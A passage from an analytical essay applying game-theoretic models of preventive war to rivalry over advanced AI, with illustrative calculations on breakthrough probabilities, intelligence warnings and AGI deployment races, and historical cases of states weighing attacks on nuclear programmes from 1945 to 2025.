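If the declining state can expect 0.4 a year from war, attacking now is worth 4. If its prospects slip to 0.36 next year, war then would be worth 3.6, or 3.24 today. The rising state can add up to 1 by conceding everything at stake this year, so waiting is worth up to 4.24 and beats attacking. If the declining state's prospects drop to 0.3 instead, waiting is worth at most 3.7, and it attacks. Starting from 0.4, a fall of more than about a sixth in a single year is enough to cause war. Yet the same state could sink from 0.4 to nothing over five years without fighting, if the rising state conceded enough along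 the way. The argument for attacking early therefore depends heavily on Drexler's premise that a breakthrough would be sudden.

In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if its rival would never invade. In his model, the declining state also cannot commit to fighting next year instead of accepting worse terms. If it could, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack now. A nuclear power can credibly commit to fighting an invasion, but not to fighting over a gradual loss of independence.

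Powell's version shows how the destructiveness of war changes the calculation. Let a war destroy a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and let the rival's chance of winning be about to rise by Δ. If both states care almost as much about the future as the present, war results when

Δ > *d* / (1 − *d*).

If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough to give a state reason to attack first. If the war would destroy a quarter, the rise must exceed 33 points. If it would destroy half, no rise is large enough, because it would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible for a probability.

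He also shows that preemption follows the same rule. A state that holds back today gives its rival the chance to strike first tomorrow, so the state loses power by waiting. In the formula, the difference between its chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second replaces Δ.

### A rule for when an attack would pay

Fearon and Powell describe states that can foresee a change in power, but a government worried about AI or assemblers would not know whether its rival would succeed. A simplified version of their models can include this doubt, as an illustration using numbers that have no empirical basis.

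Let *V* be the value to a state of going to war now, for each year from now on, as a fraction of everything at stake. It equals the state's chance of winning minus the losses from fighting, so a 50 per cent chance and losses of 0.1 give a *V* of 0.4. Let π be the chance that the rival achieves a decisive breakthrough within the year. Suppose the rival will concede everything during that year to avoid an attack, but cannot credibly promise what it will do after a breakthrough, which would leave the state with nothing. If no breakthrough occurs, the state can attack a year later on the same terms. An attack settles the matter permanently.

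Attacking now is worth *V*/(1 − δ). Waiting brings 1 this year and, if there is no breakthrough, the chance to attack next year. An attack therefore pays when

*V*/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(1 − π)*V*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms gives

π > ((1 − δ)/δ) × (1/*V* − 1).

The table gives the lowest yearly chance of a breakthrough that would make an attack worthwhile.

| Value of war now (*V*) | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
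|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38% | 17% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | never pays | 44% | 4% |
| 0.1 | never pays | never pays | 9% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a state with good prospects in war would attack if its rival had a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough. A state with poor prospects would wait even if it were certain to lose everything next year, because a year of total concessions from its rival is worth at least as much to it as the war.

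A state that fears falling behind is more likely to attack first if its leaders are patient, because they give more weight to what they could lose later. A leader who thinks mainly about the next few years has less reason to start a preventive war. In other settings, political scientists often expect patient governments to cooperate more, since they care about future dealings.

The assumption that the rival concedes everything strongly favours peace. If the rival instead offers nothing new, the worried state keeps only the half that it already has. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of a breakthrough above which attacking becomes the better choice then falls from 17 per cent to about 3 per cent at a *V* of 0.4, and is 44 per cent at a *V* of 0.1. Concessions during the dangerous period could therefore prevent a war, even though they cannot solve the problem of what happens afterwards.

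The assumption that a breakthrough leaves the other side with nothing has the opposite effect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's paper to superintelligence, gives a country that developed it alone a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose that the rival has a 30 per cent chance of building superintelligence this year. If there is a 50 per cent chance that this would be decisive, π is 15 per cent, just below the threshold for a state with a *V* of 0.4. Somebody who shares Fearon's doubts about escaping nuclear retaliation might put the chance that it would be decisive at 5 per cent, which would make π only 1.5 per cent. A state's decision to attack therefore depends directly on how likely it thinks a lead is to be decisive.

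Passing the threshold would not make war certain. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, the conditions in Fearon's paper are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, and explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The models identify when a government has a reason to attack but do not predict whether it will. The government would also need some way to estimate π.

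### When retaliation makes war worse than losing

A war between nuclear powers could leave the attacker worse off than losing everything at stake. Suppose that *V* is −1, so that war is as far below losing everything (0) as keeping everything (1) is above it. Then no value of π makes an attack worthwhile, because even if the breakthrough were certain, the state would end up at 0, which is better than −1.

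An attack could pay only if the government thought that living under its rival would be worse than the war. Let *L* be the yearly value of life after the rival's breakthrough, which the earlier calculation set at zero. The condition becomes

π > ((1 − δ)/δ) × (1 − *V*)/(*V* − *L*),

provided that *L* is lower than *V*. With *V* at −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a government that puts *L* at −2 attacks when the chance of a breakthrough exceeds 22 per cent. If it puts *L* at −1.5, the threshold is 44 per cent. At −1.2 it never attacks, though it considers subjugation worse than war, because it would still rather enjoy one more good year first.

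For most of a country's people, this condition would be hard to meet. Foreign domination can be brutal, but more of them would probably survive it than would survive a nuclear war, unless the dominant power meant to exterminate them. Rulers may see it differently, since they could lose their power and perhaps their lives. Powell describes a related problem in which a faction chooses war because victory would help it stay in office, even though a settlement would be better for the country as a whole. Fearon, in Perry World House's volume, thinks it plausible that Kim Jong Un would launch missiles if he believed he was losing power in North Korea. But rulers who start a nuclear war might not survive it either, and the leading state could offer to leave them in office. They would then face the commitment problem again, because they would have to decide whether to trust that offer.

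A state's willingness to attack first also depends on what it thinks its rival's success would mean. IAPS assumes that China can observe American AI well and that its fear of losing its independence would roughly match the real danger. It adds that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first, expecting China to make better use of the technology. They might also doubt that Washington could control what its companies had built. A government with these views would have little reason to risk a war.

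*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* draws a more worrying conclusion from the commitment problem, but it attributes the danger to the lack of a guarantee about how a rival would use superintelligence, rather than to the superintelligence itself. If the rival could guarantee that it would share the economic benefits and not trample anyone, other countries would find this far more attractive than nuclear war. Even a partial guarantee would therefore weaken the case for attacking.

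To prevent the breakthrough, the state that is behind must attack beforehand, while the leader's nuclear forces are intact and any new defences are unfinished. Its own retaliation may still be effective then, but the leader's is too, so the lagging state's *V* is likely to be strongly negative.

Mueller notes that preventive attack might also appeal to a state that already had advanced AI and wanted to preserve its advantage. If AI had by then weakened the rival's ability to retaliate, the leader's *V* could be positive, and it might attack. On these assumptions, the leader might have more to gain from a war than the frightened laggard Drexler worried about.

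### An attack that only buys time

The models of preventive war assume that war settles the dispute permanently. In Fearon's model the winner decides the issue for all later periods, and in Powell's the winner takes everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem when neither side destroys the other. After a limited war, the rising state could recover and start rising again.

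The objection is especially serious for AI. Bombing a data centre would not erase what researchers know, and a government could copy its AI models to other sites. Mueller lists ways to make such attacks less effective, including the ability to rebuild and spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. An attacker might do great damage and still gain only a few years.

Suppose that a state enjoys benefits worth 1 a year until its rival's breakthrough and nothing afterwards. The rival has a 20 per cent chance of success each year, and the discount factor is again 0.9. If the state does nothing, its future is worth about 3.6. If an attack removed the danger for ever, its future would be worth 10, so the state would gain from attacking if it lost less than 6.4 in the war.

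| What the attack achieves | Gain, before the cost of attacking |
|---|---|
| Ends the danger for ever | 6.4 |
| Delays it by five years | 2.6 |
| Delays it by two years | 1.2 |
| Delays it by one year | 0.6 |

A government that expected to lose three years' worth of benefits in the war would attack if doing so would stop the rival permanently, but not if it would only delay the rival by five years. An attack might also provoke the rival into trying harder. If the rival's yearly chance of success rose to 40 per cent after a two-year delay, the gain from attacking would shrink from 1.2 to less than 0.1, before subtracting any losses from the war.

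A delay can be worth more than this if the state uses the time well. Two years might be enough to put the quicker countermeasures in place, which would give the state some of the benefits of a permanent solution.

Powell describes another reason a state might choose war over trying to keep up indefinitely. If protecting its forces against each new improvement cost 0.3 a year, the discounted total of all future spending would be 3. A war that ended the threat for less than 3 would look cheaper. This reasoning also fails if the war only interrupts the competition, because the state would have to pay for the war and then resume the spending.

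These objections have much less force when the attacker has little to lose. If sabotage meant giving up only half a year's benefits, even a one-year delay would be worthwhile. Mueller points out that some ways of attacking AI projects require very little investment, and that a state has little reason to hold back from such an attack even if it will probably fail. The attacker's losses stay small only if the rival doesn't retaliate on a much larger scale.

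## How uncertainty about a rival's progress changes the decision

The rule for when an attack would be worthwhile depends on π, the chance that a rival achieves a decisive breakthrough within the year. No government could know π exactly, and Drexler argues that this uncertainty is one reason a frightened rival might attack. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is may attack too soon, but it may also keep waiting until the breakthrough has happened.

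### Doubts about the technology, the timing and the rival's aims

A government may doubt that the breakthrough is possible. Bas and Coe (2012) argue in *Arms Diffusion and War* that such ignorance usually favours peace. Most new weapons change the balance only modestly, so a government with no idea what is coming has little reason to fight over it. War becomes more likely when everybody knows what the next technology is and expects it to matter a great deal. AI seems to lie between these cases. Nobody has seen superintelligence used in a war, but a government that believed predictions that it would bring dominance might act as if it had seen this happen.

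A successful demonstration would end this doubt and speed up the race. Bas and Coe assume that once one state has a new weapon, its rival becomes at least as likely as before to get it, and probably more likely, because the rival now knows the weapon works and can try to steal it. The leader would then have reason to fear losing its advantage soon.

Rival states may be unsure which of them is closer to a new weapon, as well as when it will arrive. Suppose two equal states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, and being the only one with the weapon would raise that to 90 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance of getting the weapon this year, neither expects the balance to move against it, and in Bas and Coe's model neither attacks, however powerful the weapon is. If one has a 30 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent, the state that is behind expects its chance of victory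 to fall by 8 percentage points. A lagging state that wrongly thinks the race is even will therefore not attack, while a state that wrongly thinks it is behind may do so, especially if it expects whoever gets the weapon first to start a war to keep its monopoly.

Governments can also be unsure what a rival would do with its power. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which a declining state does not know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. Mild containment gives the rising state less reason to fake cooperation, so its cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. A sudden breakthrough might leave too little time to gather evidence of a rival's intentions.

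Doubt about a rival's aims can make a trusting government more likely to attack and a fearful one less likely, as the nuclear example in the previous section shows. The government in that example valued war at −1. If it were sure that the rival would take everything in dispute and do no further harm, an outcome worth 0, it would never attack. If it were sure of an outcome worth −3, it would attack once the chance of a breakthrough exceeded 11 per cent. If it thought these two outcomes equally likely, the threshold would be 44 per cent.

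### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival will achieve a decisive breakthrough within the year. Its intelligence service watches for a warning sign, perhaps that the rival's best researchers have stopped publishing. The sign appears in 80 per cent of cases when the rival really is that close and in 10 per cent when it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be close in 50, and the sign would appear in 40 of those. It would also appear in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be genuine, so after one alarm the chance that the rival is close is

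(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

| What the government has observed | Chance that the rival is close |
|---|---|
| No warning system | 5% |
| One alarm | 30% |
| Two independent alarms | 77% |
| A warning system, but no alarm | 1% |

About seven alarms in ten are false, so after an alarm the chance that the rival is close to a breakthrough is about 30 per cent. In the previous section, a state with fairly good prospects in war had reason to attack once that chance exceeded 17 per cent, so a single alarm would be enough. Without the warning system, the state would have put the chance at 5 per cent and not attacked. It now attacks in 135 of the 1,000 situations, and in 95 of those the rival was not close.

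The same warning system can also prevent wars. If the rival made no concessions, the threshold would fall to about 3 per cent, and the state, with its estimate at 5 per cent, would attack without any alarm. In 865 of the 1,000 situations, the system would stay silent, which would lower the state's estimate to 1 per cent and give it a reason to wait. Better information can therefore make war more or less likely, depending on how frightened the government already was.

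Waiting for a second, independent alarm would cut the mistaken attacks from 95 to about 10, but the government would miss 18 of the 50 real cases instead of 10. This works only if the second alarm has a different source, since two reports from the same defector are little better than one. A sudden breakthrough also might not leave enough time to wait.

### Hidden programmes and attacks without proof

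A rival can try to hide its progress. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study states that gain power by choosing to invest in their militaries rather than by growing richer. If an adversary can observe that decision perfectly, peace holds because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. If the adversary might miss it, a state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. The adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

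A simple game with invented numbers shows how imperfect detection could deter a secret weapons programme. A state loses 1 by running a programme and gains 10 if its rival doesn't interfere. If the rival attacks, the state loses 10, whether or not it was arming. The rival loses 3 by attacking, but would lose 10 if it let the weapon appear. If the rival detects at least 45 per cent of programmes and attacks whenever it finds one, the state can expect no profit from arming in secret, and the rival doesn't need to attack when it finds no programme.

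In this game, a state that detects only 20 per cent of its rival's weapons programmes cannot deter the rival just by threatening to attack the programmes it finds. It also cannot attack every time it finds nothing, because then the rival would never arm and the attacks would be pointless. The two sides' incentives balance when the state attacks in 83 per cent of the cases in which it has found nothing, and seven in ten of those attacks hit a rival with no programme. At 40 per cent detection, it still attacks in half of those cases. A small further improvement, to 45 per cent, removes the need for any of these attacks, so transparency can keep the peace without being perfect.

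Bas and Coe consider a different kind of secrecy. In their model, a state that already has the new weapon knows that its rival is trying to build one, but not when it will succeed. Let Δ be the fall in the leader's chance of winning a war once the rival has the weapon, *c* the combined yearly cost of war to both sides, and *w* what the leader can expect each year from a war now. With δ as the discount factor again, the leader attacks if

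π × (δ / (1 − δ)) × (Δ − *c*) > 1 − *w*.

The left side is what the leader expects to lose later by letting the rival catch up. The right side is what it gives up this year by fighting instead of accepting total concessions. If the rival's catching up would cut the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 50 per cent, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 a year, and δ is 0.9, the leader attacks when π exceeds about 14 per cent.

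If the leader can see every step of the rival's progress, it waits until the rival is about to succeed and then attacks. Suppose instead the leader knows only that the rival will succeed within ten years, with each year equally likely. The rival's chance of success is 10 per cent in the first year. If the rival has not yet succeeded, the chance rises to 11 per cent in the second year, 12.5 per cent in the third and just over 14 per cent in the fourth. The leader attacks at the start of the fourth year, by which time the rival has had a 30 per cent chance of finishing. If success could come at any time in twenty years, the leader waits for thirteen, and the rival has a 65 per cent chance of finishing first.

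So concealment can make an attack less likely, contrary to what Drexler's argument seems to require. But it does this by making the breakthrough more likely to surprise the leader. Bas and Coe think this may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date and considered even 1951 unlikely. Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot show whether this estimate or the cost of a war mattered more.

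A rival's claim that its progress is slow would reassure the leader no more than a promise not to attack, since the rival would make the claim whether or not it was true. Inspections could reassure the leader if progress is slow. If progress is fast, the rival has a reason to keep inspectors out, and the leader may see its refusal as a warning.

In a later model, from *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), the rival chooses whether to invest, and the watching state observes both effort and progress imperfectly. Unless the two states reach a deal, the watching state again waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. Much then depends on chance, which affects when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out. The results can include surprise breakthroughs, crises over suspected progress and preventive wars that may be mistaken.

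In the 2012 model, the leader can use its own experience to judge how long each step takes. A state without its own nuclear programme, or a state racing towards superintelligence, has less to go on. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause war, but that earlier models predict too much of it because they leave out this uncertainty. The finding is less reassuring when the danger is a sudden breakthrough, since a government that expects a rival's steady growth to continue may stay calm only because its forecast is wrong.

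### When doubt takes the place of weapons

A weak state may also want its rival to overestimate it. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one. The small power can invest in advanced weapons, though the investment may fail. It can then admit or refuse inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power's leader may be a hawk, who attacks regardless; a dove, who never attacks; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed.

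Inspections can unexpectedly give the small power more reason to arm. An opportunistic big power cannot promise to leave it alone if the inspectors find nothing, so in an equilibrium with full disclosure, the small power always tries to arm. It has less need for real weapons if it can keep the big power unsure whether it is armed. For example, an opportunist that would gain 2 by attacking an unarmed country and lose 8 by attacking an armed one should hold back if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the country is armed.

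When weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity reduces arming so much that even opportunists prefer it to inspections, but when weapons are cheaper, some opportunists would rather know the truth. Ambiguity can also hurt the small power, because some opportunists will attack it even though it is armed. The small power might still refuse to reveal its weapons, for fear of being taken for a reckless regime that might pass them to terrorists. Baliga and Sjöström mention Saddam Hussein, who refused to dispel doubts about weapons he no longer had.

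These results depend on the small power wanting to arm when it cannot hide whether it has weapons. If weapons cost too much for it to want them, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity, and the usual case for inspections holds.

The argument applies poorly to an unfinished superintelligence. In the model, doubt deters an attacker because the weapons may already work. An AI project that might succeed next month cannot be used to punish an attacker today, so doubt about it gives a rival a reason to hurry. Ambiguity could help a lagging state more if it concerned a cyber weapon that the state might be able to use at once. The state would want its rival to overestimate its current forces and underestimate its progress towards a breakthrough. That may be hard to achieve, because an impressive AI system is evidence of both current strength and progress.

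### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Parts of an AI project are very hard to hide. A foreign government can count chip purchases, watch data centres being built, estimate their power supply and follow the careers of well-known researchers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are still unreliable guides to progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much, and satellites cannot detect them.

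The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how hard it can be to judge a rival's progress when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It had developed R1 with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required. According to a report quoted by AI Frontiers, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But R1's low cost was more surprising than its capabilities, so it doesn't show that a state could hide a decisive lead.

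At recent rates of algorithmic progress, an analyst who counted all of a rival's chips correctly but misjudged its algorithms by a year could be wrong about its effective computing power by a factor of three to ten.

Even an accurate count of chips does not show what they are for. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Commercial demand weakens such evidence. If the warning sign in the earlier example appeared in 40 per cent of harmless cases instead of 10, then after one alarm the chance that the rival was close would rise to only about 10 per cent, below the 17 per cent threshold. A government that reasoned carefully would then react less to each alarm, but a frightened one might not.

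Outsiders can test the models that a company releases, but the most important model for early warning may be an unreleased one. Even stealing the company's internal reports might not reveal how close it is to a breakthrough, since Anthropic's own researchers have relied on their impressions to judge how much AI speeds up their work. Drexler's premise about concealment is that only the developer knows how close it is, but with AI, perhaps nobody would know until the acceleration had begun.

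Intelligence reports, like stolen models, go out of date faster as progress speeds up. If a rival's AI doubles in capability every week, its current system is 256 times as capable as the one described in an eight-week-old report. AI Frontiers makes the same objection more generally, that a breakthrough might happen before rivals could identify it and respond.

The two leading powers may not be equally well informed about each other's progress. According to AI Frontiers, security at American AI companies is very lax, while Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate, though many of them publish their models. If so, China would see an American lead more clearly than the United States would see a Chinese one. Such spying also creates suspicion, because an agent positioned to measure progress is usually well placed to steal the technology.

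### Whether seeing more would keep the peace

Debs and Monteiro's result gives good reason to hope that transparency would help, since the threat of war can deter a state that cannot arm in secret. Bas and Coe's 2012 model suggests that transparency can be harmful near the end of a race, when the other side can see exactly when to attack. The results differ because the watched state in Debs and Monteiro's model is still deciding whether to arm, knowing that its rival will see, while in Bas and Coe's it is already trying to get the weapon and cannot agree to stop.

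AI development in the United States and China looks more like the second situation. Companies in both countries have been investing for years, largely for commercial reasons, so neither government can now deter the other from starting. Transparency might still deter a later step, such as handing all AI research over to AI systems, if both governments agreed the step was dangerous and could tell when someone had taken it.

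*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes another danger near the end of a race, which is that the state that is behind might rush out an unsafe AGI instead of attacking. The argument rests on what the paper calls the "suicide region", in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off for it.

Suppose that a state loses 1 by deploying AGI, which has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the state that deploys it gains *P* and its rival gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both states lose 100. The leader expects 0.9*P* − 10 − 1, and the follower expects −10. Both face the same expected loss of 10 from catastrophe, so leading is better than following whenever *P* exceeds about 1.1. But deploying is better than having no AGI at all only if *P* exceeds about 12.2. Between those values, each state deploys to stop the other from doing it first. A worse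 catastrophe widens this range by raising the upper value without changing the lower one.

The comparison assumes that if one state holds back, the other will go ahead. Early in the race, reliable monitoring could remove that assumption. A state that knew its rival could not deploy AGI for years could work on safety until *P* exceeded 12.2. Near the end, monitoring would have the reverse effect. A lagging state that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy whatever it had, which the paper regards as self-defence. The paper makes this point only in words, since its equations compare the payoffs at the moment of deployment and do not include monitoring.

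The sprint also requires the lagging state to be close enough to have a system to deploy. Even then, a rushed system would probably be more dangerous than the leader's. If the leader's AGI had a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe and the rushed one had 40 per cent, the risks would no longer cancel out, and the lagging state would gain by deploying only if *P* exceeded about 52. The paper covers the opposite error, where each state believes its own system is safer. A state that put its own risk at 10 per cent and its rival's at 20 would deploy even for a prize of zero, because it would think deploying reduced the danger.

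The paper's remedy is to combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. In the example with equal risks, a 30 per cent share would raise the value at which states start to race from 1.1 to 2.8, and an equal split would remove the reason to race. For this to work, the lagging state would have to believe that the winner would still hand over the share once the winner had nothing left to fear.

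## What states did when a rival neared a decisive weapon

Several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival that was trying to build an atomic bomb. Some of their leaders left a record of what they feared, what they planned and why they attacked or held back. No government has yet faced this decision about a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so these earlier decisions are the closest available test of Drexler's warning that a threatened state might attack while it still could.

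### The American monopoly and its end

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has called U.S. nuclear superiority in the years after that test a "wasting asset," because the lead would be worth less as the Soviet arsenal grew. According to an H-Diplo roundtable on his work, he believes scholars have often underrated the appeal of preventive war during the Cold War.

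Gentile's history of American planning for preventive war between 1945 and 1950 also describes the idea as widespread. Leaders who advocated preventive war were often cryptic about it, because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. But in August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, spoke publicly in favour of a war for peace, and the government disowned his remarks. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, had ruled out preventive war two months earlier.

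The United States also had military reasons for restraint. In the late 1940s its air force had few atomic bombs and limited means of delivering them. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the 1950 paper that rejected preventive war, judged an attack only a little more promising. It said a very heavy first blow might give the United States the prospect of building general superiority in a long war. It also warned that this chance was shrinking, because the growing Soviet force could hit American bases and might soon make Britain doubtful as a forward base.

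The United States therefore had a clear preventive motive and did not act on it, but this is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears. American leaders were choosing between peace and a long war they might not win, whereas the leading state in Drexler's argument could overpower its rivals at once. American leaders also overestimated how much time they had.

Four years after the Soviet test, the United States still had nearly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Some prominent Americans kept calling for preventive strikes during the 1950s, but by then an attack carried a growing risk of nuclear retaliation.

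### China's bomb in 1964

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. He seriously considered using force to keep China from building one, according to the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The options included attacking Chinese nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy key plants. Fuhrmann relies on William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed the American debate from government documents.

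American officials held back from attacking China's nuclear program partly because they thought the military losses would be too high. They also did not foresee a major shift in the balance of power, since China would have a few bombs and little ability to deliver them to the United States, which already had thousands. The decision fits Powell's model of preventive war well, because in that model a small expected shift cannot justify a destructive war.

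In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China carry out a nuclear test than start an unprovoked attack. But if the United States were fighting China for other reasons, they would look closely at striking the nuclear sites. China tested its first bomb the following month.

Five years later, during the border crisis of 1969, the Soviet Union also seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities, even though China by then had a small nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders did not carry out an attack.

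### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

Israel was less patient with Iraq. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and that was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Israel had considered an attack for years and had approached Iran about a joint one in 1977. Iran declined, but it bombed the reactor itself in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and did little damage.

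Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said after the raid that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and the country would have been lost, which he compared to another Holocaust. In the terms of the earlier model, he judged the future after Iraq's success to be far worse than a war. The attack killed only ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, and Iraq was already fighting Iran, so even a short delay could be worthwhile.

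How much Israel's raid delayed the Iraqi programme is still disputed. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) notes that France stopped helping the programme after the raid. Senior members of George W. Bush's administration believed that the raid had worked and had probably spared the United States from facing a nuclear Iraq in 1991. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which used new Iraqi sources, found that the raid had mixed effects and triggered a covert weapons programme. Some Iraqi nuclear facilities escaped American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed. By destroying a reactor that inspectors could visit, Israel may have made Iraq's nuclear work harder to detect.

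Israel carried out a similar strike in September 2007, when it bombed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria that had not yet begun operating. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, had first asked President Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy for the air force but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. Few governments condemned Israel for the strike.

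Neither Iraq nor Syria was close to a bomb when Israel attacked. In Bas and Coe's models, a state waits to attack until its rival seems about to succeed, but Israel struck earlier, while each programme still depended on one building. The peacetime raids that did delay a weapon came well before the danger was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. A government that waits for better evidence may give its rival time to copy or hide the facilities.

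### Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025

The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the clearest case of a war to stop a nuclear programme that did not exist. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq, and on 7 March 2003 the agency's head told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

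The Bush administration called its policy preemption, but its reasoning was that of preventive war. The administration also had other motives, so the invasion of Iraq does not show the effect of nuclear fear alone. Still, the invasion resembles the mistaken attacks that Debs and Monteiro's model allows for. It also suggests that accurate inspections can fail to prevent a war if the government considering an attack does not believe the findings.

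Iran's programme was real and large. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack was less likely than media coverage often implied. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, and an attack would probably achieve little because Iran had dispersed its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild without much foreign help.

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States then bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. One condition behind the 2012 forecast had changed by then, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024. Early estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to one to two years, according to the Pentagon in July 2025. The IAEA also lost the ability to verify the whereabouts of roughly 440 kilograms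 of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, which left outsiders less able to tell how close Iran was to a bomb.

### A statistical test of when states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested what distinguished them from the many cases in which a state left a rival's programme alone. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if the two states had fought each other before, if the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two governments had divergent foreign policy interests.

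The statistical model gives earlier violent conflict a coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If there were no association, chance would produce a result this strong about once in 200 tries. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the study is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure. This confirms the calculation but does not show whether a different list of cases would give the same result.

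In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. Yet these concerns come up repeatedly in individual cases. Fuhrmann himself writes that they helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. Indian leaders called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because they expected condemnation abroad.

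Part of the explanation may be that the data set includes attacks that governments only considered. A government that plans an attack but abandons it for fear of retaliation still counts as having seriously considered one. The risks of attacking could therefore have little effect on whether leaders consider an attack but a large effect on whether they carry it out. The study also covers only programmes in states without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show that governments would ignore the prospect of nuclear retaliation.

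### Who attacked, and whom

The table lists the main peacetime cases, leaving out attacks made during wars that had already begun.

| Target | State that considered or made the attack | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | No | No attack |
| Soviet Union, 1950s | United States | Yes | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | No | No attack |
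| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Yes | No attack |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | No | No attack; Washington did not agree to help |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | No | Reactor destroyed |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | India | None tested | No attack; one plan cancelled at the last minute |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | None tested | Diplomatic agreement |
| Iraq, 2003 | United States and allies | No | Invasion |
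| Syria, 2007 | Israel | No | Reactor destroyed |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and United States | No | Sites bombed |

Governments considered attacking more often than they attacked, and the true gap is probably wider than the table suggests, because air raids are hard to conceal while records of plans that a cabinet rejected may never be released. The number of attacks also depends on what qualifies as peacetime. Fuhrmann and Kreps found only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and early 2012, both by Israel. They did not include the American missile attack on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993, or the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, which hit one site relevant to the nuclear programme.

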